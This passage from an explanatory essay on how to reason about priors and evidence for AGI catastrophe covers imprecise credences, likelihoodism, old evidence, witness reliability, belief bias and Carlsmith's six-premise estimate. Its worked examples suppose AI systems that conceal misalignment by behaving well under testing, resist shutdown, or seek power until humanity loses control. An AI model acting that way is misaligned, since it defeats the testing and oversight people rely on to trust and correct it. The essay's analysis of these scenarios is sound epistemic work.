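People on both sides offer explanations of this kind for each other's priors. One is that sceptics find it comforting to expect a normal future and dislike thinking about the alternative. Another is that worried people enjoy feeling that they live at the most important moment in history, or belong to groups that attract and reward worriers. The 2022 tournament partly fits the explanation about groups, since its experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup.

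Schoenfield offers a test for when such a story should reduce someone's confidence. Suppose you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a drug in your coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. You should clearly become less confident, but the reason could be either that your answer might be false or that your reasoning might have been irrational.

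For a permissivist, only the second reason can be the right one. A person who grew up in a religious community might have become an atheist elsewhere, on the same evidence. If both views are rational, the upbringing only determined which one the person holds. The belief might still be false, but so might the belief of someone who reached it alone, by careful thought. If the possibility of error were enough reason to give up a belief, nobody could keep any belief in a permissive case.

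Wishful thinking resembles the drug, because it leads people to a comfortable conclusion whatever the evidence. If Alice notices that she stops reading whenever an article gets frightening, she should trust her 0.1% estimate less. A generally calm temperament is more like the religious upbringing. She could keep a prior that came from it under Schoenfield's test, provided the prior is rational, but not under Hanson's argument.

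When someone acquired a view can also matter. Schoenfield is more suspicious of views people pick up in graduate school than of those they grew up with, because views acquired later are more likely to conflict with the rest of their standards. Someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 20% within months of joining a new circle of friends has a particular reason to check which arguments caused the change.

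Selection into a group mainly weakens the evidence from its members' agreement. Suppose 1,000 people read an argument for AGI risk, 50 of them find it convincing, and those 50 go on to work in AI safety. A survey of the field would find that everyone accepts the argument. If about 50 of the 1,000 readers would have found it convincing whether or not it was right, the survey result has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same applies to a survey of a company whose worried employees have all left.

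None of these stories supports the opposite conclusion. If comfort entirely explains Alice's 0.1%, she loses a reason to believe it without gaining one to believe 20%. She should ask what her estimate would be without the bias, which might be 0.5% or 5%. She may also have corrected for the bias already. A commenter on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* compares learning about a gene for optimism with finding that your past estimates were too high. If you have already tested and adjusted your estimates, learning about the gene gives you no reason to adjust them again.

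An origin story about why someone holds a belief does not answer their argument for it. If Bob gives a reason why an AI system could resist being shut down, pointing out that he enjoys feeling important does not rebut it. His motives might explain why he looked for the argument, but Alice can check its premises without knowing anything about him. Origin stories are also easy to invent. An engineer at an AI company could have a motive to think AI is safe, since that is reassuring, or dangerous, since that makes the work seem momentous. If someone could tell such a story about any credence, it is very weak evidence against the one they are attacking.

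### Refusing to give a single number

Alice could also deny that she has an exact prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a model in which a person's state of belief is a set of credences, like the views of a committee whose members each update by Bayes' rule. If the members' credences range from 0.1% to 20% and they see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the new range is 1% to 71%.

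A committee can represent attitudes that a single number can't. In a classic example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice suggests that they think red is more probable than blue, and the second suggests the opposite. No single credence in blue fits both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 does, if people prefer bets whose chances they know.

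Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes a related approach. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three answers to the question of whether a star will come up:

- **Belief** is 1/6, because you know that one side of the six has a star.
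- **Probability** is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't have one.

For AI risk, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C/(C + N). Two experts can therefore have the same probability even if one is much more ignorant than the other.

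| | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| 25%, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 25%, almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |
| A possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5005 |
| A possible concerned person | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.9985 |

The two versions of 25% would change by very different amounts given new evidence. If the nearly ignorant expert found a little more evidence of danger and moved 0.002 from ignorance to C, their probability would double to 50%. The same move could hardly change the probability of someone who thinks they already know everything relevant.

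The last two rows show that a sceptic and a concerned person could have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups in the 2023 discussion, since each seemed to have positive reasons for its view. But nobody asked them how strong they thought the evidence was for and against a catastrophe, and Lohn recommends that policymakers ask this as well as the usual question about probability.

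Those are useful questions to put to someone who says "that is my prior", but they don't remove the need for a prior. The 1/3 for the die assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. If each unseen side is instead equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 5/12. The same change in assumption raises the nearly ignorant expert's 25% to 49.9%.

### When a range is too wide

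A range of probabilities can still guide action when every value in it leads to the same decision. Someone who puts the risk between 0.1% and 20% should support a precaution that is worthwhile above 0.05% and oppose one that is worthwhile only above 30%. If the threshold is 5%, different values in the range lead to different decisions, so the range doesn't settle the choice.

The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that imprecise credences lead to bad choices. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same claim, in succession. The first wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second does the reverse, so taking both earns $5 for certain. With any single credence you would accept at least one of them, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But if your range is 10% to 80% and you bet only when every credence in it favours the bet, you will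 turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5. You could adopt a rule to take the second bet whenever you have taken the first, but Elga objects that your earlier choice doesn't change what the second bet is worth. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga's argument does not succeed.

Combining experts' estimates can make a range wider still. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32 and their combined Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to evidence against a catastrophe, one standard combination rule makes both values 0.042. Lohn acknowledges that different methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities.

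A very wide range may also never get narrower. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers people who think that their committee must include every credence compatible with the evidence. Take a coin of unknown bias. One kind of committee member reasons as if they had already seen h heads and t tails, so after n real tosses with k heads they give heads on the next toss a probability of

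**(h + k) / (h + t + n)**

Suppose the coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row. A member who started with a million imaginary heads and one imaginary tail still gives heads a probability of 99.9%. For any amount of evidence, a member could start with enough imaginary heads to resist it. If the committee has no limit on how many imaginary flips its members can start with, its range stays at practically 0 to 1 however many times the coin is flipped. Vallinder argues that this problem affects almost all the beliefs of a person represented by such a committee.

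To fix this, one could leave out the most stubborn members, but before the first toss no evidence counts against them. Vallinder therefore concludes that choosing a committee is largely subjective, much like choosing a single prior. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, is more optimistic, arguing that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem and can be combined with uniqueness. But if Alice replaces her 0.1% with a range from 0.01% to 1%, Bob can still ask why it stops at 1%.

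## Whether an argument can be judged apart from the prior

Alice and Bob might agree on how much an argument should move them even if they never agree on whose prior is right. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is with and without a catastrophe, and neither number is the probability of a catastrophe itself. So Alice, who starts at 0.1%, and Bob, who starts at 20%, can both give an argument a ratio of 3, just as two doctors can agree about a test's error rates while disagreeing about how common the disease is.

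### Likelihoodism

Some statisticians and philosophers think science should stop there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists hold that statisticians should ask only whether the evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and only when the probabilities involved are completely objective. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated their main principle, the law of likelihood, in 1965. Evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if

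**P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂)**

and most likelihoodists use the ratio of the two probabilities to measure how strongly. A. W. F. Edwards, a geneticist and statistician, built a general method of inference on this idea in 1972, and the statistician Richard Royall defended it in 1997. The philosopher Elliott Sober sees the law at work in some of the greatest scientific arguments. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* mentions two of his examples, Darwin's case for common ancestry and Arthur Eddington's observation that starlight bends near the sun during an eclipse. Eddington didn't need a prior for Einstein's theory to see that the theory made this much bending more probable than Newton's did.

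Royall uses a card example to show the limits of the law of likelihood. You shuffle an ordinary-looking pack and turn over the top card, which is the ace of diamonds. That was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and had a 1 in 52 chance if the pack is normal, so the evidence favours the trick pack by a ratio of 52. Royall treats what the evidence supports and what to believe as separate questions, so he doesn't conclude that you should believe in the trick pack. A Bayesian who thinks that one pack in 10,000 is a trick pack would raise the probability from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

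In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo takes the example to show a defect in the law. Whichever card you turn over, someone can afterwards think of a hypothesis under which that card was certain. People can likewise make up a story about a hidden danger from AI that accounts perfectly for every item in the news.

Gandenberger, in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, objects that likelihoodism assesses evidence but gives no guidance for belief or action. Someone who knows only that an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3 can't tell whether to support a pause in AI development. In *Likelihood*, his 1972 review of Edwards's book, Hacking had come to doubt whether a given ratio means the same thing in two unrelated inquiries. Vieland (2016) calls this the evidence calibration problem. A Bayesian can answer that a ratio of 3 triples the odds whatever the prior,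 although this answer does require having a prior.

People with different priors can still agree on a ratio, but disagreement about the probabilities that go into it can prevent this. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* points out that people don't always share these probabilities, while they do share some priors, such as those that come from historical records. Nobody has counted how often eminent scientists warn about technologies that turn out to be harmless, so Alice and Bob could easily disagree about how strong a warning from Hinton is.

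### Hypotheses that can be true in several ways

People can disagree about the strength of evidence even when they agree on how likely each specific hypothesis makes it. Suppose you draw the ace of diamonds and consider whether the pack is a trick pack, made of 52 copies of one card. If every card is equally likely to be the copied one, the chance of seeing the ace of diamonds is 1 in 52, the same as for a normal pack, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the only trick packs on sale consist of aces of diamonds, the ratio is 52. Two people who disagree about which trick packs are common can therefore disagree about how strongly the ace supports the hypothesis of a trick pack.

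"AGI causes a catastrophe" is a composite hypothesis of the same sort. Suppose that developers test an AI and it behaves well. Alice and Bob agree on three invented probabilities for this result:

- 0.9 if AGI will cause a catastrophe and the AI is concealing its misalignment (goals that conflict with what people want)
- 0.3 if AGI will cause a catastrophe and the misalignment is open
- 0.725 if there will be no catastrophe

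If c is the share of possible catastrophes that involve concealment, the probability of good behaviour given a catastrophe is

**P(good | catastrophe) = c × 0.9 + (1 − c) × 0.3**

| Value of c | P(good given catastrophe) | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (Bob) | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 71% | 0.725 | 1 |
| 10% (Alice) | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The good result should make Bob slightly more worried and Alice less worried. If both had started at 10%, Bob would go to 11% and Alice to 5%. They agree on every probability in the list and, in this version, on the prior for catastrophe. They differ only about c, which is a prior for how a catastrophe would happen.

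An odd result from the 2023 discussion between sceptics and concerned participants was that two mass killings by AI would have slightly reassured the concerned group. This may be because people who mainly fear AIs that hide their aims until it is too late could see an open attack as a sign of a more manageable kind of danger.

Alice's ratio won't stay at 0.50 either. Good behaviour is three times as likely with concealment as without it, so each good result triples the odds that a catastrophe, if it comes, will involve concealment. Her value of c rises from 10% to 25%, 50% and then 75% over the first three results. If each test is independent given the type of AI, the ratios for four good results are 0.50, 0.62, 0.83 and 1.03. The first three reassure her and the fourth worries her very slightly, even though all four results are the same.

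Likelihoodists know about this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is above 0.65. The probability of a run of tosses on that hypothesis depends on how much weight each chance above 0.65 gets, and likelihoodists consider such weights too subjective. They therefore restrict the law of likelihood to simple hypotheses, which give the evidence one definite probability, and this restriction excludes almost everything people argue about in discussions of AGI risk.

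Alice and Bob could instead split the hypothesis and report a ratio for each part. Compared with no catastrophe, good behaviour favours concealed misalignment, with a ratio of 1.24 (0.9/0.725), and counts against open misalignment, with a ratio of 0.41 (0.3/0.725). They agree on both figures and can now see that they disagree about c. This is an improvement, but the hypotheses can be split further. "No catastrophe" might cover well-aligned AIs, which behave well with probability 0.9, and flawed AIs that developers catch in time, which behave well with probability 0.2. A three-to-one mixture gives the agreed 0.725, but equal shares would give 0.55 and raise Bob's overall ratio to 1.53.

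Comparing only the best-fitting version of each hypothesis also avoids the weights, but it gives a vague hypothesis credit for whichever version fits best, however far-fetched that version is. For example, "some kind of trick pack" gets a ratio of 52 whatever card turns up, since one of its versions always fits perfectly.

### Arguments that bring no new observation

In the testing example, Alice and Bob learned a test result. Many arguments about AGI contain no new evidence of that kind. A reader may have known for years that companies are trying to build more capable AI, that software often does things its makers didn't intend, and that powerful groups tend to get their way. An essay may simply point out what these facts together imply.

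In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour showed that Bayes' rule has trouble with such cases. If you are already certain of E, then E has a probability of 1 whether or not H is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so E can't change your credence in H. Yet scientists regularly support new theories with old evidence. By 1915 astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory didn't explain. When Einstein found that general relativity explained it, he rightly became more confident in the theory.

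In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber traces this problem to standard Bayesian theory's idealised assumption that reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. The usual justification is that anyone who doubts a logical truth should accept some bet against it, which they would be sure to lose. A logically omniscient Einstein would have taken Mercury into account the moment he thought of general relativity. Such a reasoner could learn nothing from an argument based on known facts. Garber thinks it absurd to demand logical omniscience of people, since not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

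On Garber's account, Einstein's new evidence was the discovery that his theory implied the known orbit. Garber lets a claim of the form "H implies E" have a probability below 1, so learning that it is true can change other credences. Theories built to fit E from the start are an exception, because their prior already includes the fit. Similarly, an author who designs a story of AI takeover around the known faults of today's systems gains no further support for the story by pointing out that it matches those faults.

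Garber proved that a discovery of this kind can raise a consistent person's credence, but not that it must. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relax the assumptions, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* objects that their version is either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and thinks ordinary Bayesian theory can handle the problem. One ordinary method is to ask how probable E would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. That is easy for the roll of a die but much harder for a fact like "software often misbehaves", because so many of people's other beliefs about technology depend on it.

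Garber's idea can still show what happens when someone learns that familiar premises imply an unwelcome conclusion. Suppose that Alice and Bob each give a 20% chance that all the premises of some argument are true. Neither has connected the premises with AGI, so both initially treat them as independent of whether there will be a catastrophe. They then learn that the premises imply a catastrophe. This rules out the combination of true premises and no catastrophe, so they scale up the probabilities of the other three combinations until they add up to 100%.

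| | Alice before | Alice after | Bob before | Bob after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premises all true, catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.025% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Premises all true, no catastrophe | 19.98% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Some premise false, catastrophe | 0.08% | 0.1% | 16% | 19.0% |
| Some premise false, no catastrophe | 79.92% | 99.875% | 64% | 76.2% |
| **Catastrophe in total** | **0.1%** | **0.125%** | **20%** | **23.8%** |

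The argument has the same likelihood ratio for both of them, 1.25. In general the ratio is

**1 / (1 − q)**

where q is the probability that the premises are all true if there will be no catastrophe, as judged before learning of the connection. With q at 20%, the argument is weak. With q at 90%, because the reader has excellent independent reasons for every premise, the ratio is 10. (This assumes that the reader was equally likely to learn of the connection in each of the three combinations that remain.)

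Alice and Bob both started out thinking there was a 20% chance that the argument was sound, meaning that it is valid and all its premises are true. Bob now puts the chance at 4.8%, and Alice puts it at 0.025%. Alice has to keep her estimate low to be consistent, because a sound argument has a true conclusion, and so an argument can't be more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true. Two people who agree on how far an argument should move them may therefore still be unable to agree on whether it is sound if they disagree about the conclusion.

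### Implausible conclusions and unreliable sources

In that calculation, Alice was sure that the conclusion followed from the premises. With a long informal argument, she may doubt that too. People who see an algebraic "proof" that 1 = 2 know it contains a mistake before they find the hidden division by zero, because they know the conclusion is false. An essay about AGI might contain an equally well-hidden mistake, and its author might be careless or biased.

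The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offered a simple model of such doubts in 2003. A source is either reliable, in which case it makes a claim if and only if the claim is true, or unreliable, in which case it makes the claim with a fixed probability a, whether or not the claim is true. Let r be your initial trust in the source (the probability that it is reliable) and h your prior for the claim. After the source makes the claim, the two results are

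**likelihood ratio for the claim = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]**

**new trust in the source = rh / [rh + (1 − r)a]**

Suppose that r and a are both 50%. The third reader below starts out thinking that a catastrophe is likely.

| Prior for the claim | Likelihood ratio | Claim afterwards | Trust afterwards (from 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (Alice) | 3 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% (Bob) | 3 | 43% | 29% |
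| 70% | 3 | 88% | 58% |

All three readers triple their odds because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior h. But in this model, a reader's trust in the author rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is less than a. The same essay therefore makes Alice almost certain that its author is unreliable and makes the third reader trust the author more. All three are responding correctly, given their priors.

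How well this works depends on the quality of those priors. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes 2018) gives the example of a witness who says that the Earth is flat. Hearing this should make you slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the witness. In Merdes's simulations, updating trust this way can do better than a fixed guess about reliability if people's background knowledge is accurate enough, but it fails systematically when conditions are bad. If Alice's 0.1% is badly wrong, she will learn to distrust the people who could have corrected her.

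Some improbable claims should not reduce trust in the person making them. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) considers a witness who tells the truth 75% of the time and announces that ticket 1 has won a fair lottery with 100 tickets. The claim had only a 1% chance of being true, but so did any other announcement the witness could have made, so trust in the witness stays at 75% and the probability that ticket 1 won rises to 75%. Suppose instead that ticket 1 already had a 75% chance of having won, and a second, equally truthful witness names ticket 2. Trust in this witness falls from 75% to 43%, while the probability that ticket 2 won rises from 1 in 396 to 43%.

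McGrew argues that a claim damages trust when it is improbable compared with the alternatives, not when it is improbable only because it is specific. Meeting a neighbour called June with a collie called Daisy is improbable in all its details, but nobody would doubt a friend who reported it. They would doubt a friend who reported that June was with an elephant called Daisy. For Alice, an AI catastrophe is improbable in the way the elephant is, but a detailed account of which company will build AGI first and in which month might be improbable only because it is specific, like the collie.

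A witness's interests also matter. McGrew imagines a woman whose brother threatens her to make her announce his ticket as the winner of the fair lottery. The chance that she is telling the truth falls from 75% to 8% if she announces his ticket, and rises to 83% if she names a different one. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI should usually count for more from someone who loses money or friends by giving it.

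A source that loses trust by making an unlikely claim can regain it when independent sources agree. Bob's trust in the first source falls from 50% to 29% when it makes the claim, then rises to 46% when a second, equally reliable source makes the same claim and to 58% when a third does. Madsen tested this prediction experimentally, and participants' trust fell after one unlikely report and recovered as other sources agreed.

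Agreement between independent witnesses can even support a strange claim more than an ordinary one, which Bovens and Hartmann discuss in *Testimony* (2003) as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose that half of all witnesses are unreliable and that unreliable witnesses name a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects, one witness makes the named suspect 75% likely to be guilty, and a second independent witness who names the same suspect makes it 90%. If there are 100 equally likely suspects, the first witness makes it only about 50%, but the second makes it 99%, because two unreliable witnesses would rarely pick the same name. This helps an argument for AGI risk only if people reached the same unusual conclusion independently.

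The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have applied Bayesian reasoning to everyday arguments, including some that textbooks class as fallacies. On their view, the strength of an appeal to authority, for example, depends on how reliable the authority is on that subject, and the claim's prior probability affects how convincing the conclusion is.

### Belief bias

All this could easily become an excuse for calling any unwelcome argument bad. Psychologists call one version of that mistake belief bias, the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises by whether the conclusion is believable.

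*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic read four short passages, each containing two premises. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. The four conclusions covered every combination of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable.

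One pair of premises, for instance, was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, though few people believe it. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though everyone knows this is true. (As far as the premises go, every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette.)

The table shows how often people accepted each kind of conclusion. The last two rows come from *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024), a study in Argentina.

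| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evans and colleagues, experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| Massolo and colleagues, working alone (119 students) | 84% | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| Massolo and colleagues, in groups (120 students) | 95% | 69% | 51% | 9% |

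In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The third experiment put more emphasis on judging only what follows logically, but the bias hardly changed. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* also found this effect. People answered correctly 99% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 55% when they conflicted.

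Massolo and colleagues found that group discussion made students better at accepting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but worse at rejecting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A second study, of 115 students, replicated the improvement on valid arguments but found no significant change on invalid ones. Discussing an argument with people who already accept its conclusion may therefore be a poor way to find its flaws.

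Evans and colleagues also recorded some students thinking aloud. Of those who talked through a premise before mentioning the conclusion, 30% rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 70% of those who mentioned only the conclusion. The students chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that starting with the premises helps, but it takes little effort to try.

Reasonable suspicion concerns whether an argument contains an error somewhere, while belief bias affects judgments about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The students were told to assume the premises, which may be false too, so the falsehood of "some cigarettes are not addictive" was no reason to think that it didn't follow. The "proof" that 1 = 2, however, starts from a premise there is no reason to doubt. If you have good independent grounds for accepting the premises and for rejecting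 the conclusion, there must be a bad step in between. Alice can reasonably use her low prior to suspect that an essay on AGI contains an error somewhere, but not to decide whether step 4 follows from step 3 when she can check that directly.

In ordinary life people rarely have to assume that premises are true, so using background beliefs is often sensible. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* describes an experiment that judged people's inferences by whether the probabilities they gave were consistent. People did better than chance on most of the arguments, whether or not the premises were believable. Their most common error was to have too little confidence in arguments with unbelievable premises.

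### Using a low prior twice

A reader can avoid belief bias and still count a low prior twice. Suppose Bob starts with a 20% probability of catastrophe and 50% trust in an essay's author. The correct calculation raises his probability of catastrophe to 43% and lowers his trust to 29%. Both results come from one use of Bayes' rule and already account for the 20% prior.

Bob makes a mistake if he instead reasons in two stages, because he then counts the conclusion's improbability twice, once against the author and again against the claim. First he notes that the conclusion is unlikely and lowers his estimate of the author's reliability to 29%. An essay by such an unreliable author has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 3, and he applies this to his original 20% and ends up at 31%.

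The error grows as the prior shrinks. If Alice's prior is 0.1%, her trust in the author falls to 0.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.004. Updating in two stages therefore raises her estimate to 0.1004%, when the essay should have tripled it to 0.3%. She could read many independent essays this way and barely change her estimate, even if together they provided overwhelming evidence. In McGrew's lottery with the second witness, the same mistake would leave the probability that ticket 2 won at 16% instead of 43%.

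The lower trust is the right figure to use for the author's later claims about subjects unrelated to AGI. It is also fine to judge an argument weak and its conclusion improbable, if the reasons for the two judgements are different. The argument might be weak because it relies on a bad analogy, for example. It is a warning sign if someone's only reason for calling an argument weak is its conclusion. To guard against this, Alice can settle on a likelihood ratio for the argument before she considers the 0.1%.

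People who expect a catastrophe can make the same mistake in the other direction. The reader who starts at 70% should go to 88% and trust the author at 58%. If this reader then uses the higher trust to reassess the essay, the likelihood ratio becomes 3.8 and the probability 90%. The difference is small here, but it builds up for someone who reads mostly authors they agree with, trusts each of them more for agreeing, and therefore finds the next essay on the subject more convincing.

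## Arguments with many steps and lists of many arguments

Before Alice can settle on a likelihood ratio for a long argument, she has to know how its parts fit together. In the discussion below *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, one commenter described at length how competition between AI systems could end badly for people. Zoellner split the description into about ten points. Even if each were 75% likely to be true, Zoellner replied, together they would add up to nothing, since

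**0.75¹⁰ = 0.056**

or about 6%.

That is the right answer if the conclusion needs all ten points and they are independent of each other. If they are independent but any one would be enough, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.25¹⁰, or 99.9999%. So with the same ten probabilities, a conclusion can be very unlikely or almost certain. The commenter answered that parts of the argument were alternatives. Someone else pointed out that many details only clarify which argument a speaker is making, so the conclusion can still be true if those details are wrong.

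### Multiplying premises

Suppose the conclusion does need all ten premises. Multiplying 75% by itself is still a mistake if the premises tend to be true or false together. The general rule is

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)**

and so on for longer arguments. Each premise gets the probability it would have if all the earlier ones were true. Perhaps all ten depend on whether AI systems pursue long-term goals, so that once the first premise holds, each later one becomes 95% likely. The product is then

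**0.75 × 0.95⁹ = 0.47**

or 47%. Each later premise can still be 75% likely on its own, provided it has only a 15% chance if the first is false (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.75). Someone who knows only that each of ten premises is 75% likely can't say whether the chance that all of them are true is 0%, 75% or something in between.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would let them do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI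 risk, thought the resulting estimate much too low and gave other probabilities for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In both sets, each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's product so far | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 85% |
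| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
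| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **69%** |

Carlsmith includes the sixth premise because AIs in charge might create a good future, but that premise would be certain under the definition of existential catastrophe used here. The first premise matters more when comparing this estimate with others. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's figures imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe by then.

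Carlsmith warned that these numbers were unstable. Replacing them with low-end and high-end guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gave no new figures for the premises. Doubling premise 5 to 80% could account for the increase on its own, since it gives a total of 10.3%. Carlsmith had mentioned to Soares a possible change to that premise, because AI may tend to take over in worlds where it does a trillion dollars of damage.

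Splitting the argument up also helps to locate disagreements that two people might never discover if they compared only their totals, here 5% for Carlsmith and 69% for Soares. Soares's total is 13 times Carlsmith's. Premises 3 and 5 together account for a factor of more than 5, and the other four for only about 2.5. On premise 5, Soares thinks few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Soares also doubts that a smaller disaster would make governments act, since even the COVID-19 pandemic didn't get them to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith replies that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, did provoke a strong reaction.

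### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, so an argument with n steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever it is about, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares's own result was also lower with more steps. It was 69% for the six premises and 77% for a version that Carlsmith had condensed into three. Carlsmith's result was about 5% for both versions, but Carlsmith had tried to keep them consistent.

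Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky describes three mistakes:

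- When people imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they don't revise their view of the later ones enough.
- They leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome.
- They favour middling probabilities, so anyone can lower the total by adding stages.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk of making the third mistake. To get near the markets' figure, Silver would have needed to assign about 80% to one remaining stage and 90% to the other, and probabilities that high can sound reckless.

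The first mistake is easy to make because each premise that comes true is evidence for the theories that predicted it. Suppose Alice gives a 25% chance to a pessimistic theory, on which each of six premises is 90% likely, and a 75% chance to a reassuring one, on which each is 50% likely. Her probability for the first premise is 60%. If she used 60% for all six premises, she would get 4.7% for the whole argument. But each true premise favours the pessimistic theory by a ratio of 9 to 5, so her probabilities for the six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true, should be 60%, 65%, 71%, 76%, 81% and 85%, which multiply to 14.5%.

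The 25% is a prior, though it isn't listed among the premises. If Alice had given the pessimistic theory a 5% chance, the product would be 4.1%, and at 50% it would be 27%. Two people can therefore agree on what each theory implies for every premise and still disagree about the argument as a whole.

Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. The multiplication rule is correct, and Yudkowsky chose Silver's forecast as an example after Trump had done well, so it is weak evidence of how often the method fails. Yudkowsky also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them) will work. In a reply appended to Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that the figures had been conditional all along, and asked for more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A commenter on the post quoted a forecasting tournament participant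 who remembered the best forecasters using the approach all the time.

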